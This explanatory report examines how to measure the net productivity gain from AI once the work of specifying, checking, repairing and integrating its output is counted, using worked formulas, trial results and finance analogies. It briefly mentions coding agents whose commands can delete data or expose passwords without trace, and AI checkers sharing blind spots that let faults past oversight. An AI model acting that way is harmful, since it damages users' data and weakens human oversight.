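# Measuring How Much AI Helps After the Costs of Checking, Fixing and Integrating Its Work

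## What uplift is and where its costs arise

Uplift is the change in what a person or group can do, or how fast they can do it, because they have access to an AI system. Researchers use the word both for the help AI gives a programmer or an analyst with ordinary work and for the help it might give someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a computer network. In both cases, measuring uplift requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have achieved without the AI system, or with an older one. For example, if a programmer finishes a job in two hours with an AI tool, we need to know how long the same programmer would have taken without it.

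Uplift can be zero or negative, although the name suggests a gain. For this reason, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, calls the term a misnomer. Its meaning also differs between organisations. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the term for bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which seldom used the word, meant the improvement of one model version over another. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "uplift" for the effect of AI on productivity, and needs three definitions because people who have AI tools no longer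 do quite the same tasks as before.

Researchers also have to choose the counterfactual, which is what the comparison group can use instead of the AI. Some trials allow only a basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed mentioned GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had editors that completed lines of code before Copilot, so a trial that denied the comparison group those editors would presumably overstate how much Copilot helps.

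Most published figures about AI systems come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score might be the share of programming problems for which the model's code passes the tests. The model usually does the tasks alone, in which case the score doesn't account for anyone's time. A randomized trial instead randomly assigns people or tasks to a group with the AI or one without it. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. But randomization doesn't determine which results they record, and even a perfectly randomized trial can stop measuring time before the AI's work has been checked, fixed and integrated.

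Gross uplift is the advantage AI provides before subtracting the work of specifying, checking, correcting and integrating its output, and net uplift is the advantage that remains afterwards. *Frontier Radar #2*, an analysis of productivity by the AI news site The Decoder, gives the example of a tool that saves five minutes of writing but triggers ten minutes of review. Taken literally, that is a gross gain of five minutes and a net loss of five.

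Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, illustrates the same point with two analysts who each have to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. Both analysts get a draft from the same model. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other finds the draft convincing and hands it in unchanged after 6 minutes. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the careless analyst has saved 84 minutes and the careful one only 56. On the ledger view, which Lijo defends, time saved is the difference between two whole workflows, each of which runs until someone uses the result. On this view, the careless analyst has postponed 28 minutes of work, which will fall to whoever finds the wrong figures and will probably take that person longer.

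### One software change, from request to use

Suppose customers of an accounting software company want to export their invoices for a chosen range of dates. Building this feature by hand would take three hours of work, including tests and a colleague's review. Instead, a developer gives the job to a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands on its own. The minutes below are invented for illustration.

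| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | The developer describes the feature and points the agent to the right files | 15 |
| Generate | The agent writes the code while the developer waits | 10 |
| Check | The developer reads the code and tries it out | 45 |
| Repair | The export fails on invoices without a date, and the developer corrects it | 30 |
| Integrate | A colleague reviews the change, and the developer merges it and updates the manual | 20 |
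| Live with a missed error | Three weeks later a customer in another time zone finds invoices missing, and two other employees trace the fault | 90 |

Someone who times only the generation will report that the agent did in 10 minutes what takes a developer 180, a factor of 18. Someone who follows the change until it is part of the product finds 120 minutes against 180, a saving of one hour. And whoever is still counting three weeks later finds 210 minutes against 180, a loss of half an hour. (This assumes that the developer would have got the time zones right by hand. If not, the 90 minutes belong on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.)

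Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a summer 2026 survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. When asked what had lost them time with their coding agents, 67 technical employees gave a substantive answer. Of these, 21% mentioned specifying the work, which included writing prompts, supplying context and steering the agent. This is a share of people, not of working time, so it indicates where people lose time but gives little indication of how much.

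Generating the work also costs money for computing. Model providers bill by the token, a small chunk of text, and most of the bill comes from context that the agent sends again at every turn. At JetBrains, the median call to a model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Engineers' time still costs more than the computing, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Time spent waiting for the agent is hard to measure. In a trial that METR began in August 2025, some developers worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran, and then found it hard to report how long the original task had taken, as METR (2026) explained in a February update.

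Verification cost is the time, money and expertise spent finding out whether the output is good enough to use. In the JetBrains survey, 18% of the answers named it. With coding agents, people need to verify both the code and the actions the agent takes along the way, because a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. So the checking people do, which is what a study can time, may be much less than the work requires. Most of these developers said that agents had lightened their workload, but many also found the supervision mentally demanding, which a study that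 measured only time would miss.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes the Verification Tax, which is the cost of automated tests, human review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generation. The ratio can be low because the code is good or because reviewers approve everything. A high ratio may reflect a weak model or a risky task that deserves expensive checks.

Error-correction cost is the effort of repairing or redoing faulty output, whether someone catches the fault at review or later. Wrong or low-quality output was the most common complaint at JetBrains, appearing in 49% of the answers. One respondent described a plausible-looking fix that treated only the symptom of a bug. These complaints are evidence of error-correction cost, but the people who made them estimated the same median saving as the others, nine hours in the past week.

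Integration cost is the cost of fitting the output into existing work. Some of it recurs with every task, like the colleague's review in the example, while setup, credentials and staff training come before the first task. In the JetBrains survey, 24% of the answers named friction with the tooling, such as outages and quota limits. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) lists further items beyond licences and usage fees, including guidelines, security reviews, model approval and changes to the development process. A company can spread such costs over thousands of tasks, so they may be small per task, but a study that starts timing when the developer opens a task will miss them.

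The remaining cost is the missed error, a fault that passes review and causes loss or harm later. It is easy to leave out because it often falls on someone other than the user. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had handled colleagues' material that they suspected an AI had written, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads did so more often than others (73% against 50%). These figures are at best a rough guide to the cost of missed errors, because some of the material was sound and some may not have been written by AI. The survey's headline number is that coding agents had saved technical employees a median of 10 hours in the past week, by their own report. That question covered only the respondent's own tool, so it excluded any time that colleagues lost to the tool's output.

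The same stages also occur outside software. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes a study involving Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists saved substantial time with AI but spent some of it checking the results.

### Why people measure uplift

Productivity studies inform spending and forecasts. Spending on AI tools is no longer small. Agarwal and colleagues cite Uber, which used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and whose chief operating officer said that the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet". The forecasts mostly concern AI research itself. If AI tools make the people who build AI much more productive, AI may improve faster, and METR studies developers partly for this reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary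 framework for catastrophic risks, sets one of its thresholds at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. It warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet this threshold, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

Dangerous-capability studies inform decisions about whether to release a model and how to protect it against misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines a risk tier by whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. If too much risk remains, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make such weapons, and ties it to protections such as answer filters and access controls. The system card, or safety document, for Anthropic's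 Claude Mythos Preview lists two biology uplift trials among its evaluations. A developer can also release a model in more than one form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a September 2026 model describes two forms, and the one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

The two purposes call for different counterfactuals. A company deciding whether to pay for a new model wants to know how much better its staff would do than with their current tools. OpenAI's tier instead compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Holding the date fixed is useful because, if each model is compared only with its predecessor, every step can look small while the total danger grows. One expert in the study by Paskov and colleagues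 called this the "boiling frog" problem.

Time spent checking and repairing a model's work is a loss to an employer, but it protects the public when the user is trying to make a pathogen. A novice who cannot tell a wrong instruction from a right one may waste months on it. A study that ignores these delays would make the model seem more dangerous than it is, and could lead a company to withhold useful help from legitimate biologists. Underestimating uplift is worse, because it could contribute to the release of a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

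### How a study can err in either direction

Ignoring the work of checking, fixing and integrating AI output overstates uplift, sometimes by enough to make a net loss look like a gain. In *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), the turning point comes when the extra effort of review and integration exceeds the extra time that generation saves. The best-known case of a net loss on real work is METR's first trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025.

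Even a trial that counts every minute can underestimate uplift, because its result depends on who takes part and how well they use the tool. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. A trial of such novices measures how much the model helps people today. Someone deciding on a release also needs to know how much it will help in a few years, once people have become better at using it, and another of the experts complained that studies often confuse the two. The result also depends on the model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the AI often gave wrong advice in the 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory, and that models from 2026 do better. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities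 as a lower bound on what users may later get out of it.

People who are keen on AI can also drop out of a study's sample. When METR repeated its developer trial from August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, though lower pay may also have put some off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. The trial was therefore short of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR considers its new estimate a likely lower bound. Such an understatement is unlikely to exactly offset the costs that a study leaves out, because the two have different causes and no reason to be the same size.

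So for each kind of evidence on uplift it makes sense to ask which costs it counts:

- For benchmarks that people have regraded: did the graders only judge whether the output was correct, or did they ask whether they could use it without repair?
- For randomized trials in software and AI research: when did the clock stop, and did anyone look for faults afterwards?
- For biology trials: did the participants have to complete the whole procedure, and did the time they lost to bad advice affect the result?
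- For cybersecurity studies: did the targets resemble real systems, and who did the work of separating real findings from false ones?
- For company records: what does the count leave out? The number of commits (saved changes to code), for example, contains nothing about the quality of the code or the hours that went into reviewing it.
- For surveys: did people estimate only their own hours, or also the hours that their AI-assisted work cost somebody else?

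## How to calculate a net gain

Investors distinguish a fund's gross return, which is what its investments earned, from its net return, which is what remains after fees and trading costs. William Sharpe used this distinction in a famous 1991 argument, which *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) restates and disputes. In Sharpe's argument, a passive investor holds every share in the market in proportion to its value and therefore earns the market's return, and everyone else is active. Together the two groups own the whole market, so before costs the average actively managed dollar must also earn the market's return. Active investors pay more for research and trading, so after costs they must do worse on average than passive investors.

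Pedersen, who works for an investment management firm, replies that this holds only if the market never changes. Companies issue new shares and indexes replace their members, so even passive investors have to trade. When a company joins an index, the index funds all buy its shares at about the same time and push up the price, and active investors who bought earlier can sell to them at a profit. No fund lists this cost as a fee, because the index's own return already includes it. Pedersen treats the size of the effect as an empirical question. In a comparison of two ways of working, the baseline can likewise have hidden costs.

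Trading costs can also reverse a ranking. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015) estimated the cost of trading 23 well-known stock-picking strategies, using data that mostly start in 1963. A "reversal" strategy, which buys shares that fell behind their industry in the past month and bets against those that pulled ahead, earned 0.98% a month before trading costs. A strategy that buys cheap, profitable companies earned 0.82%. But the reversal strategy replaces about 90% of its holdings every month, and the other only about 3%. Trading costs of 1.78% a month turned the reversal strategy's gain into a loss of 0.80%, while the other strategy still earned 0.77%. The most effective way to reduce costs that Novy-Marx and Velikov tested was to set a stricter rule for buying a share than for keeping it, which leads to fewer trades.

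In *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo*, Chen and Velikov (2019) call gross returns "simply not profits" and roughly estimate the net return of a typical trading strategy. The strategy earns 30 basis points a month before costs (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Each month it replaces 15% of the shares it holds and 15% of those it bets against, and each replacement costs about 100 basis points. The net return is therefore 30 − 2 × 0.15 × 100 = 0 basis points a month.

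*Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023), a later and larger study, found that trading costs reduced the average return of 204 strategies from 68 basis points a month to 44. The average after costs was only 9 in the years after the strategies were published, and 4 when counting only those years from 2006 on. Trading costs explain only the drop from 68 to 44. The rest has other causes, such as investors learning about the strategies and some of the original results being flukes, so it would be a mistake to blame the whole drop on trading costs. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by comparing a benchmark score with a workplace result for a different model or year and blaming the whole gap on checking and integration.

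Investors call the gap between a portfolio's returns on paper and its actual returns implementation shortfall. *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) gives the example of Value Line, an investment newsletter whose recommended portfolio returned 26.2% a year on paper from 1979 to 1991. The real Value Line fund, which made the same trades slightly later, returned 16.1%. Leinweber adds that nobody can observe the true cost of a trade, because it depends on what the price would have been without the trade. Investors therefore compare what they paid with the price when they decided to buy.

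With AI, even that substitute is usually missing. Markets record the prices of trades, and brokers charge commissions, but no invoice records the 25 minutes a developer spends reading an agent's code, and the developer may not remember how long it took. Trading costs are in the same unit as returns, so an investor can subtract them. The costs of using AI come in different units, as working hours, computing bills and damage. The hours are the easiest to start with.

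### Expected time per task

Suppose someone gives a task to an AI system, reviews the output, and does the task by hand if the review turns up a fault. The average time this takes depends on the following quantities:

- *h* is the time the task takes without AI.
- *s* is the time spent specifying the task for the AI.
- *v* is the time spent reviewing the output.
- *q* is the acceptance rate, the share of outputs good enough to use without repair.
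- *m* is the share of faulty outputs that pass review.
- *d* is the later cost of a missed fault, in minutes of somebody's work.
- *K* is a setup cost, such as training and configuration, that serves *N* tasks.

Every task costs *s* and *v*, whatever the AI produces. A share *q* of the outputs needs nothing more. Of the faulty ones, the reviewer catches a share 1 − *m*, each of which costs another *h* minutes of work by hand, and misses a share *m*, each of which costs *d* minutes later. A faulty output therefore costs (1 − *m*)*h* + *m*·*d* on average. Multiplying this by the share of faulty outputs, and adding each task's part of the setup cost, gives the expected time with AI:

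T = s + v + (1 − q)[(1 − m)h + m·d] + K/N

The time saved is *h* − T, and the speedup is *h*/T. For example, a task might take 120 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 10 minutes to specify and 25 minutes to review, and the acceptance rate is 60%. Reviewers miss a fifth of the faults, and each missed fault adds 300 minutes. The setup took 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, and serves 200 tasks.

| What the count includes | Minutes with AI | Speedup |
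|---|---|---|
| Specifying only | 10 | 12x |
| Review as well | 35 | 3.43x |
| Redoing faulty output by hand, if review catches every fault | 83 | 1.45x |
| Missed faults as well | 97.4 | 1.23x |
| Setup as well | 109.4 | 1.10x |

None of these numbers is extreme, and the AI gets more than half of the tasks right, yet a twelvefold speedup shrinks to a gain of a tenth. Setup averages only 12 minutes per task, but it takes 107 tasks to recover the full 40 hours, because the AI saves 22.6 minutes per task before setup is counted. A team that gave up after 50 tasks would have lost time overall.

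Averaging the speedups of individual tasks can also give the wrong overall speedup, even if every minute is recorded correctly. If review catches every fault, 60% of the tasks take 35 minutes, a speedup of 3.43x, and 40% take 155 minutes, which is slower than working by hand (0.77x). The average of these speedups is 2.37x. But a hundred such tasks take 8,300 minutes instead of 12,000, a speedup of only 1.45x. The average is too high because it gives too little weight to the slow tasks, which take up most of the time.

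The baseline needs the same care, as in Pedersen's objection to Sharpe. People may make the same mistakes without AI, as with the time zones in the invoice example. Suppose 5% of tasks done by hand contain a fault that nobody notices until later, and each fault also takes 300 minutes to deal with. This adds 15 minutes to the average task done by hand, for a total of 135. It also adds an average of 15 minutes to each task redone by hand after the AI fails, so the average time with AI rises from 109.4 to 114.2 minutes. The speedup therefore rises from 1.10x to 1.18x.

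The formula also omits time spent waiting for the AI, which belongs in *s* if the person can do nothing else meanwhile. It leaves out false alarms too. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a tenth of the good outputs and redoes them, that adds 7.2 minutes per task and lowers the original 1.10x to 1.03x. Finally, the formula treats review time as fixed, although reviewers may need longer for some kinds of output.

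### The break-even acceptance rate

How often does the AI have to be right before it saves time at all? If review catches every fault and there is no setup cost, the AI saves time when *s* + *v* + (1 − *q*)*h* is less than *h*. Subtracting *h* from both sides leaves *s* + *v* < *q*·*h*, so the acceptance rate has to exceed

q* = (s + v)/h

In the example, the break-even success rate is 35/120, or 29%. Specifying and reviewing take 35 minutes for every task, and each success saves 120 minutes of work, so the AI needs to succeed on slightly fewer than one task in three. This rate depends heavily on the length of the task. If specifying and reviewing still took 35 minutes but doing the task by hand took only 40, the AI would have to be right 88% of the time.

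With missed faults and a setup cost, the same steps give

q* = 1 − (h − s − v − K/N)/[(1 − m)h + m·d]

Missed faults raise the break-even rate in the example from 29% to 46%, and setup time raises it to 53%. The assumed acceptance rate of 60% is only slightly higher. A small error in that estimate could turn the reported gain into a loss, as could an error in *d*, which is the hardest value to observe. If a missed fault takes up more than about 430 minutes instead of 300, the gain disappears.

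These figures assume that a person who finds a fault throws the output away. Repairing it is often quicker. If a repair takes *r* minutes, *r* replaces *h* inside the square brackets. With *r* = 30, the time with AI falls from 109.4 to 80.6 minutes, a speedup of 1.49x. The break-even rate changes even more. When nothing is missed and there is no setup time, it becomes 1 − (*h* − *s* − *v*)/*r*, which is below zero if a repair takes less than 85 minutes. The AI then saves time even if every output is faulty, because starting from a flawed draft is still quicker than starting from nothing. This is one reason why a benchmark that marks outputs only as right or wrong can understate how useful a model is.

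Repair can also take longer than starting again, for example when a developer has to understand a large amount of unfamiliar code. At 150 minutes per repair, the break-even rate in the simple case is 43%, compared with 29% for redoing the work. Redoing the task then makes more sense, but someone may spend an hour on failed repairs before realizing this.

In the example task, the AI saves time only if someone reviews its output. Skipping the 25-minute review leaves 10 minutes of specifying plus, in 40% of cases, 300 minutes of later trouble. Leaving setup aside, that averages 130 minutes, compared with 97.4 with review and 120 by hand. With a better model, skipping review could be faster. Review saves time when (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)(*d* − *h*) exceeds *v*, and with these numbers it stops doing so once the acceptance rate passes 83%. However, that calculation treats *d* as known, and people who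 stop reviewing the output lose one source of information about how much time its faults take up.

### Scores that take account of cost

For tasks that a program can retry many times before a person takes over, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. If an attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer takes four attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is $2. When a model never solves the problem, the cost is infinite. The paper therefore also calculates a "frontier" cost, which is the price of the cheapest option for each problem, whether a model or a human expert. It assumes the expert is almost always right.

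The division is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Erol and colleagues estimate the success rate separately for each problem. This matters because an average acceptance rate of 60% could mean that the model solves every problem 60% of the time, or that it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. In the 120-minute example, suppose review catches all faults and the person tries the AI a second time after a failure before doing the task by hand. The second try lowers the average from 83 to 68 minutes if the model solves every problem 60% of the time, but raises it to 97 minutes if the model can never solve 40% of the problems.

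Somebody also has to recognise the correct answer. Benchmark graders can do this because they have an answer key. To show how this can mislead, Erol and colleagues instructed a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to pick answers at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Random answers cost so little that the frontier cost per question came to about $0.0002. It was $8.07 with the best of ten real models, released in 2024 and early 2025, and a human expert available for the questions where the expert was cheaper. Nobody could use the guesser without the answer key, because its right answers look just like its wrong ones. They suggest excluding such guessers, penalising failed attempts, or shuffling the answer options and requiring the model to choose the same answer each time.

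The cost-of-pass framework can include the cost of checking each attempt, but its main results leave it out. Including it can change which model is cheaper per correct answer. In an invented example, a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, so its cost-of-pass is 50 cents. A better model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so its cost-of-pass is $2.50. If a person also checks each attempt at a cost of $25, the cheap model costs $125.50 per correct answer and the better one $33.75, because the person has to check an average of five attempts from the cheap model and 1.25 from the better one. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, includes expert review and rework in its cost estimates.

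Cost-of-pass takes the cost of an attempt as given, but users can often spend more to let a model work for longer. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), used a chart from METR to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour on tasks of the most economical length and $13 an hour near the limit of its abilities. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour near its limit, compared with $120 an hour for a software engineer. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates. His method probably also overstates costs near the limit, because it divides a budget large enough for the model's longest successful tasks by the length of a shorter task. These models are also out of date. Still, a model's best score can cost far more per hour of work than a slightly lower one, so the best score alone is a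 poor guide to what the model is worth.

METR's expenditure-adjusted score deals with this by asking what level of spending would be best for the user. It needs a utility function, a rule for how much a given score is worth at a given cost. The calculation finds the spending level with the highest utility, and then the score that would be equally attractive if it were free. In symbols, if *p*(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x*, the adjusted score *p̂* satisfies

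U(p̂, 0) = max U(p(x), x), with the maximum taken over all x ≥ 0

Suppose a solved task is worth $100, and agent A solves 50% of tasks at $5 per attempt, 70% at $15 or 75% at $40. Subtracting the cost from the expected value gives $45, $55 and $35, so it is best to spend $15. A free agent that solved 55% of tasks would be worth the same, so A's adjusted score is 55%. Agent B solves at most 60% of tasks, at $2 per attempt, so its adjusted score is 58%. B is the better choice, although A can solve more tasks. If a solved task is worth $1,000, it is best to spend $40 per attempt on A, whose adjusted score rises to 71%, while B's is just under 60%.

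The ranking therefore depends on how much a success is worth, which differs between users. METR's expenditure horizon can be calculated without putting a value on success. It is the budget up to which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Both calculations can leave out the cost of checking if they count only the computing bill as spending.

### Choosing a common unit

Costs can be subtracted from benefits only when both are in the same unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether there is a gain at all. In the 120-minute example, with no missed faults or setup, the AI saves 37 minutes. Suppose a developer who costs $60 an hour specifies the task and redoes the faulty outputs, while a senior colleague who costs $150 an hour does the extra review that the company requires for AI output. By hand, the task costs $120. With AI, it costs $58 for the developer,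 $62.50 for the reviewer and $5 for computing. The total is $125.50, so the company spends $5.50 more even though the work takes less time.

Both answers are valid. Measuring in minutes treats an hour of a scarce expert's time as equal to anyone else's and leaves out the computing bill. Measuring in money includes both, but makes the result depend on local wages. When Erol and colleagues recalculated their results with Indian pay rates, cheap models looked slightly better than before, because having an expert make up for their failures cost less. Measuring in money also hides delays. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer didn't lower the cost-of-pass on any of the six datasets they tried. But the runs can happen at the same time, so a user who cares mainly about speed gets a more reliable answer with almost no extra wait.

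Harm is the hardest of the three to convert. A certain loss of $100 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million have the same expected cost, but a small firm might not survive losing $1 million. Erol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their score, and Ord notes that a failed attempt is sometimes much worse than no attempt.

Rare harms are also hard to measure. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 missed faults take 200 minutes each to deal with, and the remaining one leaks customer data and takes 100,000 minutes. The average is still about 300 minutes, as in the example. But a team that does 200 tasks will miss only about 16 faults, and the chance that one of them causes the leak is less than 2%. The team will most likely conclude that a missed fault takes 200 minutes and that the speedup is 1.18x instead of 1.10x. A careful study of one team would not correct this, because the evidence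 for the higher average comes from the few teams that had a leak.

A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If an employee saves an hour and a customer loses an hour to a missed fault, the total is zero, but the employee still has a reason to keep working the same way. With dangerous capabilities, the user's gain is itself the harm. A model that shortens an attacker's work by a month may matter little if the attacker would have succeeded anyway, while one that saves no time but raises the chance of success from 1% to 10% matters a great deal. Hours saved don't measure that difference, and a sum of money does so only after someone has assigned a monetary value to the lives at risk.

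## Why checking AI work can cost so much

The example in the previous section assumed a 25-minute review for every task. In practice, review can take anywhere from a few seconds to longer than the task itself. If an AI system claims that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, a calculator can confirm this at once. If it recommends a five-year business strategy, no test exists, and an expert can only give an opinion. Without a quick test, the effort needed for checking depends on how much the checker knows, how visible the faults are, and how much harm a missed fault would do.

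Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, disputes the common assumption that checking a text is easier than writing one. *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Feigh, 2026) cites research showing that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read, and that they find easily readable text more believable. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so their mistakes lack the clumsy wording that might give away careless human work. Expertise helps, but people often use AI for work they could not do themselves. In one study Feigh cites, seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

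It is also hard to know when to stop checking a report, whereas someone writing one usually knows when it is finished. The checker doesn't know whether the report contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing, the report may be sound, or they may have missed an error.

In theory, a checker should continue as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute of later work. Suppose a draft has a 40% chance of containing a fault, every ten minutes of checking halves the chance that a fault remains, and a fault takes 300 minutes longer to fix later than now. The first ten minutes save 60 minutes on average, the next ten save 30, and the next ten save 15. Another ten would save only 7.5, so the checker should stop after half an hour and accept a 5% chance that a fault remains. If the fault took 3,000 minutes longer to fix later, the checker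 should continue for an hour. But people rarely know any of these numbers for the draft they are checking.

People also don't check as steadily as the calculation assumes. Airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, and Feigh expects the same with AI errors. People become less vigilant when a system usually performs well. They are also less likely to fix a mistake if fixing it would take more work, and every fix needs another check.

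Higher stakes justify more checking, though in the example ten times the damage justifies only twice the checking time. Yuvaraj (2025) goes further in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, arguing that for lawyers, who have a duty not to mislead courts, any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Courts in Australia and elsewhere have reprimanded lawyers for submitting inaccurate AI-generated material. But a duty to check doesn't determine how long the check takes. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but may have to read the whole judgment to confirm that it supports the argument.

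### Tasks that are cheap to automate and expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

c = w × t / S

where *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. Automation pays when it costs less than a person's wage, and verification is affordable when it costs less than a fixed budget. This gives four kinds of task:

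| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate, which moves them from the bottom row to the top, but tasks in the right column stay there because they are no cheaper to check. Eventually every task is cheap to automate, and useful automation is limited by how much checking people can afford. Companies may still use AI for tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the harm.

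Checking could become more expensive. People gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, there may be fewer experienced checkers later. Those who remain may also charge more. If an expert checks twice as fast as a colleague but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

The formula for verification cost is the weakest part of the model. It multiplies the checker's wage by the entire time it takes to find out whether the work was right, as if the checker did nothing else in the meantime. At $100 an hour and an experience level of 1, a result that can't be confirmed for 2,000 hours costs $200,000 to verify, even if reading it takes an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the checker is responsible for the outcome until then, which makes more sense for an investor than for an editor. They also count a check as ordinary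 production once a computer can do it, as with an automated software test. Verification therefore remains a human bottleneck partly by definition, and we can't use the model to estimate how much of today's checking computers will take over.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, having one AI check another lowers the measured cost of verification, but the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. They represent this with a "correlation penalty", a multiplier that makes the AI's behaviour drift faster from what people want. They assume the multiplier is much greater than one and don't estimate it from data.

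A simple calculation shows why such a penalty could be large. Suppose 100 outputs each contain a fault, and two AI checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time, so 4 faults get through. If they have identical blind spots, 20 get through. Someone who sees only that the checkers agree can't tell which case applies. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which uses several evaluators to test AI on unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, acknowledges that agreement among evaluators doesn't reveal how often they are wrong, because they may share errors.

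Still, an AI checker can be useful even if a person has the final say. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an agent that checked 82 social media photos overnight. Caulfield reviewed all 82 checks and thought they were far better than almost anyone could have produced by hand. The agent had done the slow work of searching for earlier versions and existing fact-checks. Caulfield had spent about a month building the agent and had eight years of experience with automated fact-checkers, so a beginner might have found the results much harder to judge.

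### Human effort on longer tasks

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, considers how human effort changes as tasks get bigger. The model treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. An AI agent can guess what the user wants for most of them, but a share ν (the Greek letter nu) is new to it, and there the user has to explain. The user also has to check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces, each at a fixed average cost per decision. Total human effort is therefore

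H = (ν + c_verify + c_correct + c_divide) × E

Effort is proportional to the size of the task, so a task twice as large takes twice the effort. A better agent can save a great deal of work by reducing the four numbers in brackets, but effort stays proportional to task size unless all four are zero.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions were new to the agent. Human effort per decision was about 1 unit without AI, 0.84 with a weaker agent, and 0.36 with a stronger agent that caught most of its own errors. Almost all of the difference between the two agents came from correction, which fell from 0.49 units to 0.04. Specification, or explaining what the user wanted, took 0.30 units with both agents, so it made up most of the effort that remained with the stronger one. Verification fell from 0.05 units to 0.02, but it was small in both cases because Liang chose small values for it.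 When 80% of the decisions were new, human effort with the weaker agent was 1.99 units per decision, about twice the effort of working without AI.

Liang acknowledges that the straight-line relationship follows directly from the assumptions, and that the prediction most likely to be wrong is that effort is either proportional or constant, with nothing in between. One decision about a program's design can settle hundreds of smaller ones, and an agent that learned the user's preferences as it worked would need fewer explanations over time. The assumption that people must inspect a fixed share of the output is also doubtful. A random sample of 400 items gives almost as good an estimate of the error rate in a million items as in 10,000. But sampling doesn't find the faults in the items left unchecked, so it is of little help when a single fault could do serious damage.

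### How faster work can make a queue longer

Even if AI reduces the total hours of work, results can arrive later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that handles one task at a time while the others wait. Tasks arrive at random. With AI, most of them need only a short review, but sometimes a fault gets past the reviewer and the team has to do a long repair, which delays every task behind it. If the team provides one hour of attention per hour, the average wait before work on a task begins is

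W = λ × mean(T²) / [2 × (1 − λ × mean(T))]

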